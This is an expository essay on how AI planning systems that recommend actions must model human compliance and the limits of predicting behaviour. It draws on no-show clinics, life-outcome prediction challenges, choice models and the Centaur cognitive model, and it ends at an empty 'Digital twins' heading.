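# Planning for people with AI: how well human behaviour can be predicted, and what happens when people do not follow the plan

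## What a plan for other people takes for granted

Many AI systems now advise people on what to do. A driver-assistance system proposes an acceleration, and a hospital's software proposes a treatment. A person makes the final choice, so the result depends on what that person does with the advice. The planner is the AI system, or the people using it, that chooses recommendations to bring about some outcome. A planner with excellent information and a great deal of computing power may still fail, because it does not control what people do.

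### Commanding, recommending and forecasting

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a command as "do this" with no reason except the speaker's will. Counsel comes with reasons that concern the listener's good. A promise to obey can bind someone to follow a command, but Hobbes argued that no one is bound to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it.

It is often unclear whether machine advice is meant to benefit the person receiving it or the organisation giving it. A clinic may propose Tuesday evening because it suits the patient's working hours, or because the clinic has empty appointments then. Hobbes called advice "exhortation" when the adviser presses it hard for his own benefit, and he thought poorly of counsellors who did this. Patients may well share his suspicion, which is one reason to expect some of them to refuse.

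A forecaster doesn't need other people to do anything and only adjusts to what is coming. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard illustration. One official facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, while another sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella decision requires only the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain, which even an accurate forecast can't show.

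Recommendations are rain dances. The planner issues them in order to change what people do, so it has to know how people respond to being told. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, write this down compactly. Let $r$ be the recommended action, $a$ the action the person takes, and $x$ the circumstances. The planner wants the recommendation with the lowest expected cost,

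$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid r,\,x)}\,[\ell(a, x)],$$

where $\ell(a,x)$ is the cost of action $a$ in circumstances $x$, and $P(a \mid r, x)$ is the probability that the person does $a$ after hearing $r$. If the planner could command and be sure of obedience, $a$ would equal $r$ and $P$ would drop out. Since it can only recommend, it needs an estimate of $P$. That estimate is a human model, meaning any rule or program that outputs what a person or group will probably do in a given situation.

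The $r$ inside $P$ is easy to overlook. A program trained on old records usually estimates what people do when nobody advises them, but the planner needs an estimate of what they would do if it advised them. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the resulting decisions can differ. An organisation with limited help to give can rank people by risk, or by how much the help would change their outcome. Suppose one patient misses 85% of appointments with or without a free taxi, and another misses 50% without the taxi and 10% with it. Ranking by risk sends the taxi to the first patient, whose attendance it doesn't change. There can be good reasons to put the worst-off first anyway, as Raji and colleagues point out, but an organisation should choose that priority openly rather than inherit it from its software.

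### A clinic whose patients may not come

NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) reports that patients missed eight million outpatient appointments in England in a year, 6.4% of the total, at an estimated cost of £1.2 billion. The share fell to 5.6% in 2024-25, according to the official figures in *Summary reports*. The clinic below is invented, and its numbers are rounder and worse than these.

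Patients telephone for an appointment, and the clinic suggests a time. The state is everything relevant that the clinic knows at that moment, such as which slots are free and what the caller's record contains. An action is something the clinic can do in that state, such as suggesting a morning or an evening, or putting a second patient into a slot that already has one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, for instance "suggest an evening to anyone who has missed a morning". Each booking uses up a slot, which changes the state for the next caller. Mathematicians call a problem with this structure a Markov decision process, provided that the state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Amalina and An, 2026) models a clinic this way, with each patient's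 predicted chance of not turning up as part of the state.

The clinic can compare policies by their expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Left to themselves, all patients choose mornings, and 80% of them turn up. This is their baseline behaviour, meaning what they do when they get no recommendation or ignore one. In the evening, 95% would turn up. A kept appointment is worth £100 to the clinic, and evening staff cost an extra £10 for every patient invited, whether or not the patient takes the evening slot. A morning patient is therefore worth 0.80 × £100 = £80 on average, and an evening patient 0.95 × £100 − £10 = £85. Suggesting evenings to everybody seems to be the best policy.

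With longer horizons the sum runs over time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, define the return of a policy $\pi$ as

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda^t\, r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in period $t$ (a reward now, not a recommendation) and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The planner looks for the policy with the highest return.

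### Three assumptions

The £85 rests on three assumptions, any one of which can fail while the other two hold. The first is that the clinic can predict attendance from what it knows. The second is that attendance stays predictable in the same way once the clinic uses its model or patients learn of it. The third is that patients take the slot the clinic suggests.

Prediction fails when the records lack the facts that determine what people will do. Suppose that evening appointments help only patients who work during the day, that the clinic can see just half its patients in the evening, and that its records do not list anyone's job. Even if every patient accepts the suggested time and nobody reacts to the model, the clinic will send pensioners to the evening session and daytime workers to the morning one about as often as the reverse, and it will lose most of the possible gain. This worry is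 realistic, because routine hospital records often omit the reasons why patients stay away, as Henley Business School's *How AI is helping the NHS tackle missed appointments* notes from work with a hospital trust.

Stability can fail because the plan itself changes how patients behave, even when the model fits last year's records perfectly and every patient takes the suggested slot. If the clinic starts to double-book patients who have missed appointments before, some may turn up, wait an hour behind the other patient, and decide not to bother next time, so that acting on the forecast helps to make it true. Patients may also learn that missing a morning appointment gets them an evening one, and those who want evenings may begin to miss mornings on purpose. A missed appointment in the record then no longer means what it meant when the clinic built the model.

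Economists were arguing about how predictions affect events long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to the 1920s. It recalls a distinction that Grunberg and Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which have no influence on events, and public ones, which can change them. A no-show forecast that nobody uses is private in this sense. Once a clinic uses it to decide who gets a reminder or a crowded slot, it can alter attendance, even if no patient ever sees it. A prediction can help make itself true or false. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples, a video that a platform expects a visitor to like gets a prominent place and therefore more clicks, while a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers and fills it. Sometimes there is a forecast, called a fixed point, that still comes true after everyone has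 reacted to it, but a planner cannot assume that they have found one.

Earlier efforts to help people can also make predictions wrong, though the error is harder to notice. If the clinic introduced text reminders in January, a model built on the previous year's records will overestimate how many patients miss appointments in February. Raji and colleagues call such forecasts "zombie predictions", the established term.

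Suppose the model is right about mornings and evenings and doesn't change anyone's habits, but only half the patients accept the evening slot. The compliance rate, the share of occasions on which people do what the planner recommended instead of following their baseline behaviour, is then 50%. Compliance here concerns only which slot a patient takes; the model separately forecasts whether the patient turns up. Out of 100 patients, 50 book evenings, of whom 47.5 come on average, and 50 book mornings, of whom 40 come. The clinic earns £8,750, pays £1,000 for evening staff, and keeps £7,750. It would have kept £8,000 if it had suggested nothing, so the plan that looked best is worse than no plan. The plan breaks even only when two thirds of the patients accept the evening slot. This arithmetic assumes that patients who refuse are otherwise like those who accept, which may not be true of real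 patients.

Planners easily overlook compliance because the usual methods do not account for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet observe that most algorithmic recommendations come from an optimisation that treats each recommendation as if it were the final decision.

Compliance is formally part of predicting behaviour, because $P(a \mid r, x)$ includes the probability of refusal, so a good enough human model would cover it. There are still two reasons to treat it separately. First, records from a time when nobody gave recommendations contain no refusals to learn from. Second, predicting a refusal does not prevent it. A clinic that knows exactly which half of its patients will turn down an evening appointment can avoid wasting money on them, but that knowledge does not get them to come in the evening.

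### One patient or a hundred

Forecasts of the average or the spread in a group (aggregate prediction) can be good even when forecasts of what one particular person will do (individual prediction) are poor. Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* (1843) that life tables serve insurance offices well but give a person little information about his own life, since almost every life is better or worse than the average.

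Suppose the clinic's model gives every morning patient the same 20% chance of staying away. It is nearly useless for predicting whether any one patient will come, but for a morning with 100 bookings it forecasts 80 arrivals. If patients decide independently, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so between 72 and 88 people will come on roughly nineteen mornings out of twenty. A manager can draw up a staff rota from that range without knowing which patients will be absent.

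But individual surprises cancel out in a crowd only if they are independent. Snow or a bus strike keeps many patients at home on the same day, and then the true spread is much wider than four.

Other decisions need only the individual forecast. If the clinic is deciding whether to send a taxi for one family, or to hold a two-hour specialist slot for one patient, the average over a hundred other people is a poor guide. An error in that average would do no harm if the forecast for this patient were good. So even within one clinic, whether human behaviour is predictable depends on which forecast the decision uses.

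### How good is good enough

It depends also on what mistakes cost. Consider whether to double-book. Let $p$ be the chance that the patient already in the slot stays away and $q$ the chance that the second patient does, and let the two be independent. An empty slot costs $E$, and a slot in which both turn up costs $D$. With one booking the expected cost is $pE$. With two it is $pqE + (1-p)(1-q)D$. Double-booking is cheaper when

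$$p > \frac{D}{D+E}.$$

The second patient's reliability cancels out, so the threshold for double-booking depends only on how bad a crowded slot is compared with an empty one. If a crowded slot is as bad as an empty one, the clinic should double-book when the first patient's no-show risk is above 50%. If crowding is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Amalina and An use a utilisation score that is 1 when exactly one patient attends and 0 when none or two do, which by itself implies the 50% threshold. They also give credit for avoiding double arrivals, with a weight the clinic can choose, and any such weight raises the threshold.

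The crude model gives every patient the same 20% chance of missing an appointment, so under this rule the clinic double-books either no one or, if crowding does very little harm, everyone. The forecast was good enough for planning the rota, but it cannot help the clinic choose which patients to double-book. Even a highly accurate model can have this problem. At the English rate of 5.6%, a program that never predicts a missed appointment is right about 94% of the time but cannot identify a single patient to remind.

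One model can also have different thresholds for different uses, depending on what a false alarm costs. NHS England reports that staff at Sheffield Children's hospital trust sent an extra text message to families whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 50%, and offered funded transport to those at 85% or above. A text costs almost nothing compared with a taxi fare, so the planner can tolerate many more false alarms for texts.

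*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* treats predictions as sufficient once it is cheaper to improve people's welfare by other means, such as expanding access, than by improving the predictor. The clinic, for example, might help its patients more by adding a second evening session than by working on its model for another year.

### The order of the checks

Someone deciding whether to trust such a plan would do well to start with the predictability ceiling, the best accuracy any human model can reach with the available information. If the ceiling is high enough for the decision, the next step is to choose a human model, test it on people whose data were not used to build it, and compare any plan made on simulated people with what real people do. The planner then has to consider how people react to the model, because a single person may set out to defy the forecast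 and a whole population may adjust to it. After that, it makes sense to measure how many people follow recommendations and look for the plan that does best given their effective behaviour, the mixture of recommended and baseline actions they actually take. Where one person's choice changes what is left for the next, as with appointment slots, the planner has to consider everyone's choices together. The last question is what a planner should do when people refuse.

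## Measuring how predictable the behaviour is

Before building anything, a planner can estimate the highest accuracy that predictions of the behaviour could reach. This requires past records, an exact statement of what the planner wants to predict, and some evidence of how much people's behaviour varies when their recorded circumstances stay the same.

### Stating the question

Any statement about how predictable a behaviour is must specify the outcome, the unit and the time horizon. "Will this patient miss next Tuesday's appointment?" and "Will this patient miss any appointment in the next six years?" use the same records, but the highest accuracy a prediction can reach is different for each. "How many patients will miss their appointments next Tuesday?" is different again, because the unit is a day rather than a person.

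The planner also needs a naive guess for comparison. A common score for yes-or-no outcomes is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Forecasting 50% for everyone always scores 0.25. At the invented clinic, where 20% of morning patients stay away, forecasting 20% for everyone scores 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A model for the clinic therefore has to score below 0.16 to improve on the naive guess.

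Then there is the question of how consistently people repeat their own answers. Suppose a planner asks people to choose between two options, asks again two weeks later, and finds that 82% of the answers match. Perhaps everyone has a usual choice and makes it 90% of the time. Two answers then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a model that knew everyone's usual choice would be right 90% of the time. But perhaps 64% of people never waver and the other 36% choose at random. The answers again match 82% of the time, and now the best possible model is right only 82% of the time. In general, if a share $A$ of the answers match, the ceiling on accuracy lies between

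$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The calculated ceiling is valid only if a person's two answers are independent given that person's tendencies. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the ceiling too high. If their circumstances changed between the two answers, a model with a record of the change could exceed the ceiling.

### Where the error comes from

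Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a model like this:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is everything on record about a person, and $\hat f(X)$ is the model's prediction. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Part of the learning error comes from having too few cases, and more cases would remove it. The rest comes from using the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and a better model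 would remove it.

Error is irreducible only relative to the facts on record. Suppose half the clinic's patients work during the day and miss 35% of morning appointments, while the others miss 5%. Without job records, the best possible score is 0.16. With them, it is the average of 0.35 × 0.65 and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.14. Adding records on more patients reduces only the learning error, whereas adding another fact about each patient reduces the irreducible error. The extra fact may also increase the learning error, because the model must learn about more combinations of facts from the same number of people.

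A planner can roughly estimate each part of the prediction error. If the error on held-out cases is still falling as the training sample grows, more cases will help. If a much more flexible model does clearly better, the original model had the wrong form. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates the irreducible part with a lookup table. The table predicts the average outcome among past cases with the same recorded facts, and its error on new cases approximates the lowest attainable. This works only when every combination of facts occurs many times. One of the paper's data sets had about 164 cases per combination, but in a survey with thousands of questions no two people give the same answers, so a planner has to estimate the lowest attainable error another way.

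### The share of achievable improvement

Fudenberg and colleagues define a model's completeness as the share of the achievable improvement that it captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{best attainable error}}$$

With a naive error of 0.25, a model error of 0.19 and a best attainable error of 0.17, completeness is 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%. Even a model with a completeness of 100% would have an error of 0.17. If every case were equally uncertain, that model would give the more likely outcome a probability of about 78%, and the other outcome would happen 22% of the time. But if the best attainable error were 0.24, a model with an error of 0.2405 would be 95% complete, and its forecasts would be only about 60 to 40.

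Something similar happens with real theories. In data that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, 179 students each valued 50 lotteries by naming the sure payment they considered equally good. Predicting that they would name each lottery's average payout gave a squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, reduced the error to 67.38, and the lookup table reduced it to 65.58. The theory is therefore 95% complete, but its predictions are still typically off by about eight units of money. Students valued the same lottery differently, so no rule that makes one prediction for everybody can match all their answers. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the best attainable error fell to about 55, a larger reduction than a better theory of lotteries could have achieved,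 although the test set was somewhat different.

Their study of invented coin flips had the opposite result. People tried to write random sequences of eight heads and tails, and the models had to predict the eighth from the first seven. The naive error was 0.25, compared with 0.2492 for the best theory and 0.2441 for the lookup table. The theory is only 14% complete, so psychologists have plenty left to discover, but even a perfect theory would hardly improve the forecast. Completeness is useful for deciding what to work on next, but a planner deciding whether to rely on a forecast should look at the error that remains.

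A high score can also come from a formula flexible enough to fit almost anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with a measure of how much behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the original measure scores only the best-fitting version of a theory, and proposes a variant that gives a lower score to a theory that allows many badly fitting versions.

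### Six outcomes and 160 teams

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used a long-running American study that had followed children born around 2000, mostly through interviews with the children, their parents and their teachers. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. They saw these outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept the other half for scoring and revealed results on the final held-out set only at the end.

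One hundred and sixty teams submitted valid entries, which were scored by $R^2$. This is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means that the squared error is a fifth smaller than if the model had predicted the average, but the typical error shrinks by only about 11%, since √0.8 is 0.89. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. The variables were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

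Predictions of eviction, job loss and job training had large errors for the families who experienced these events, who are the people a support service would most want to find. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that $R^2$ is difficult to interpret across these outcomes because their base rates differ so much. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a job loss.

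The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. This suggests a better algorithm would not have helped much. It doesn't prove that the teams predicted the outcomes as well as possible, because they all trained their models on the same two thousand or so families and may have shared a learning error.

### Why the errors remained

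To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse at school than the best model predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the child's results compared with the prediction. The team found three sources of irreducible error.

Some events that affected the children's schooling happened after the last measurement at age nine. The father of a girl given the pseudonym Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The survey asked about his grades for that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 on a four-point scale, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades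 recovered.

Other facts were already true at age nine, but nobody had asked about them. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother's life was in disorder, and Lola did better than predicted. In other cases the survey questions were too coarse. Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option available, to describe her relationship with her mother, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

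People can always find an explanation for a surprising result afterwards, and 40 interviews can't show how much of the error each source explains. But the interviews suggest that a few extra questions probably wouldn't have solved the problem. The neighbour mattered to Lola, a landlord who built a home gym mattered to another child, and learning from a survey that covered every such possibility would require far more families. Even if each of the existing 12,942 variables had just two values, there would be more possible combinations of values than people who have ever lived.

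### More outcomes and more people

Most other outcomes in the same survey were also hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain in $R^2$ over a regression with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

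The median was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. This may be because adult lives are more settled, though the study can't rule out other explanations. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) similarly reports that, in research on academic careers, prediction errors are substantially larger for junior scientists than for senior ones.

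*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch challenge in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The challenge had data on nearly six million people. Some researchers used government registers of income, housing, education and family ties, and others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best register model scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did so. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model, both designed to use the order of events in a person's life, scored 0.57.

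The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates F1, but the register model still had the larger error when the researchers tested both models on the same people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child and when. A model using only those answers scored 0.64, better than most of the survey entries. Enlarging the register sample beyond about 100,000 people made almost no difference.

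Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulation, because no lookup table could give it here. In the simulation, births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck, where luck determined how long conception took, whether a pregnancy continued and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data set and on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulated people never change their minds or separate. Some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 is therefore probably due to chance that the simulation left out, but nobody yet knows how much.

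Researchers have had better results with easier questions or new kinds of record. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a life up to some point, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, and both the type and the age 35.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% and 15.0% for the best older method. But the model did not have to predict whether another event would happen, and some sequences are nearly automatic, such as the end of military service after its start. When the model predicted the next event correctly, its timing was off by 1.15 years on average. When it had to date a particular later event, the average error was 4.23 years.

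*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its results suggest that a page of someone's own writing can contain information that ordinary survey variables miss, so a limit on prediction found with one kind of data does not necessarily apply to other kinds.

### The same songs in eight worlds

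Group behaviour can also be unpredictable because people influence each other's choices, which has little to do with missing facts about individuals. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what others had done. The rest were assigned at random to one of eight "worlds", which had the same songs and download counts that started at zero. They saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

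The researchers measured the unpredictability of song $i$ as the average gap between its market shares in different worlds,

$$u_i = \binom{W}{2}^{-1} \sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|,$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the song's share of downloads in world $j$ and $W$ is the number of worlds. The gaps were larger when people could see the counts than when they could not. They grew again in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest.

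Unlike in the clinic's rota, individual whims did not cancel out across thousands of people here, because the first few downloads influenced later visitors, who influenced others in turn. Knowing more about the songs or the participants would not have removed this uncertainty, since the worlds did not differ systematically in either. Downloads were still more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone, so a record company could have expected a big hit without knowing which song it would be. Influence is probably stronger in real markets, with advertising and critics, than it was from a column of download counts.

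### Knowledge that a planner cannot collect

Acemoglu (2023) summarises Friedrich Hayek's argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that information about what people want and can do is scattered among them in fragments, and that no central authority can gather and process it all. Acemoglu suggests that AI may have changed this. Sunstein (2024), in *The AI Calculation Debate*, thinks Hayek's objection still holds. He argues that even AI could not have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because adequate data did not exist.

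A planner may lack knowledge because it is dispersed or because it does not exist yet. Many Dutch couples knew that they wanted a child, but the registers had no record of it. A planner can collect some of this dispersed knowledge by asking, as the survey did. But when Bella was nine, nobody could have recorded that her father was going to die. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar point about new ventures. When the founders of Airbnb proposed letting travellers stay in strangers' homes, there were no data to show that people would do it, so the founders had to try it to find out. This argument doesn't depend on the column's examples of AI failing at simple puzzles, which are out of date.

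Sunstein says the obstacle is missing data, not randomness. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that he allows that an AI which knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. In the music experiment, someone who knew exactly who would arrive when, and in what mood, might have predicted the winning song in each world. But no planner will ever have that information, so in practice it makes little difference whether one calls the problem chance or ignorance.

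The usual reply is that planners often don't need such forecasts, just as the clinic could draw up its rota without knowing which patients would stay away. Lundberg and colleagues note that researchers can estimate group averages well even when individuals vary widely. They also expect better predictions over very short periods, or where an outcome's past value is a good guide to its next one. Cantrell and colleagues add that social services often forecast only weeks or months ahead. Sunstein himself accepts that AI may give accurate ranges of probability, and a range is enough for many plans. If 10,000 Dutch adults from different households each have a 15% chance of having a child within three years, 1,500 will do so, give or take 70, and a town could plan its nurseries from that estimate.

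This reply works well in recurring situations where people decide more or less independently. It is weaker when the average itself may change, as birth rates do, and it fails when people copy one another and the planner needs to know which option will win. It also does not help with a decision about one particular family.

People face the same missing facts as the model, so a low ceiling is no reason to leave the prediction to them. Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, argues that algorithms are often more accurate than human judges and doctors because they reduce bias and random variation in judgement. AI Snake Oil's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* is much more sceptical of tools that make consequential decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and argues that developers should carry the burden of proof. A planner can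 compare people with the model locally. If the clinic's receptionists already guess which patients will miss their appointments, the clinic should score their guesses and the model's on the same held-out patients.

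## Choosing a human model and testing it

Even when behaviour has a high predictability ceiling, a planner needs a human model that comes close to it. The simplest models are one line of algebra, and the most elaborate are language models that imitate a person using hundreds of that person's answers. Simple models need little data because they rely on strong assumptions about how people choose. Elaborate models rely on weaker assumptions, but they need far more data, and it is harder to foresee where they will fail.

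### Choice with and without noise

Economics traditionally assumes that people always pick the option that best serves their goals. Suppose two routes to work take 20 and 25 minutes, and drivers care only about time. A perfectly rational driver who knows both times takes the 20-minute route every day. The planner can predict this from drivers' goals and knowledge, without records of past behaviour. On real roads, some drivers take the slower route, but this model gives that a probability of zero.

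A noisily rational person usually picks the better option, but picks a worse one more often when the difference is small. The standard formula is called softmax:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, the sum runs over all the available options, and $\beta$ is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. If only time matters, the value of a route is minus its length in minutes. With a sensitivity of 0.2 per minute, the chance of taking the faster route is

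$$\frac{e^{-0.2\times 20}}{e^{-0.2\times 20}+e^{-0.2\times 25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73.$$

About 73% of drivers therefore take the faster route. With a sensitivity of zero, they would split evenly, and at 1 per minute, more than 99% would take the faster one. As the sensitivity grows, the model approaches perfect rationality.

A single traffic count is enough to estimate the sensitivity. If 73% of drivers take a road that is five minutes faster, the sensitivity is ln(0.73/0.27)/5, or about 0.2 per minute. The model predicts that roadworks adding three minutes to that road would cut its share to 60%. Daniel McFadden's 1974 paper on "conditional logit" made this kind of calculation a standard tool in economics. *Large Behavior Model* (2026), a paper on simulating shoppers, lists it as its first reference.

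The formula has some odd consequences. It uses only the difference in minutes, so five minutes matter as much on a two-hour drive as on a short one. It also counts nearly identical options separately. If a map starts to list the slower road twice, because drivers can join it at either of two neighbouring junctions, softmax predicts that the faster road's share will fall from 73% to 58%, although hardly anything has changed for the drivers.

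The formula also doesn't explain why the other 27% choose as they do. They may have misjudged the travel times, or they may be dropping a child at a school the planner doesn't know about. Softmax fits both cases equally well. But if the planner starts telling drivers the travel times, only those who misjudged them have a reason to switch.

### Models of particular biases

Psychological models describe how people depart from perfect rationality in regular ways. Many of them keep the softmax formula and change the values that go into it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Each rating was positive (1) or negative (0). One rule, "take the best", gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125,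 from most to least reliable. Another rule counts all four equally. If the most reliable expert likes only product A and the other three like only product B, A wins by 1 to 0.875 under the first rule, but B wins by 3 to 1 under the second.

Models like these need little data, and a planner can see why they make the predictions they do. But the planner may choose the wrong bias, or one that covers only part of the problem. Binz and colleagues point out that prospect theory, the account of gains, losses and probabilities that did so well on the students' lotteries, does not cover how people learn, plan or explore.

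### Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur to cover all these kinds of behaviour with one model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, by training it further on a narrower set of examples. The examples came from 160 psychological experiments, including memory tests, gambling tasks and problems that take several steps. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, in order. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The training penalised only errors in predicting participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict people's choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

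The researchers kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. When the paper's log scores are converted into probabilities, Centaur typically assigned a 64% probability to the choice a new participant actually made, compared with 57% for psychological models designed for the particular task and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Part of its lead may come from receiving each participant's earlier choices, which allowed it to adjust its predictions to that person's habits, whereas the psychological models used the same settings for everyone.

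Other tests used tasks less like the training data. Centaur still predicted better than Llama when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. It also did better on a gambling task with three options, although the training data only included such tasks with two options or more than three. On average, it assigned a 66% probability to the option people chose, compared with 38% for the psychological model, which used settings from a two-option task, and 33% for guessing. The training data included no logical reasoning tasks, and on those Centaur's figure was only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

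A planner often has to simulate many steps in a row, so the model must respond partly to its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur this way. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. In another task, people differed in how they learned from rewards, and Centaur's simulated sessions showed a similar mix of learning styles instead of one average style.

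The sharpest criticism has been that predicting choices does not explain them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is on the way to "a unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". A real theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories getting easier to recall over time, but they say Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern as readily as the true one. They also point out that the human participants never saw the text versions of the experiments, so the people and the model were not doing quite the same tasks.

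*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one much-studied learning task, language models given only a description of the task's structure, with no fine-tuning on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur still leads across the other experiments, but this result shows that a model can match people's choices without having learned from people doing the task.

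The researchers' claims became more modest after the preprint. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), called the model "the first foundation model of human cognition". The journal version calls it "a" foundation model and concludes that discovering general models from data is a promising research direction. It leaves turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step.

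The cause of a behaviour matters even to a planner that only wants predictions, because plans put people in new situations. Knowing the cause is a better reason to expect a prediction to carry over than a high score on old situations. But the psychological model in the three-option task was the one with an explicit mechanism, and it hardly beat guessing. So a planner has to test whichever model it chooses on situations like the ones it will create.

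Centaur can also help improve a simpler model. In the experiment with the product ratings, the language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than those in the original study, but it scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5, on a measure where lower is better. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two rules, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert, scored 71.7. This gives the planner a one-line formula that is as accurate as Centaur.

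### Digital twins

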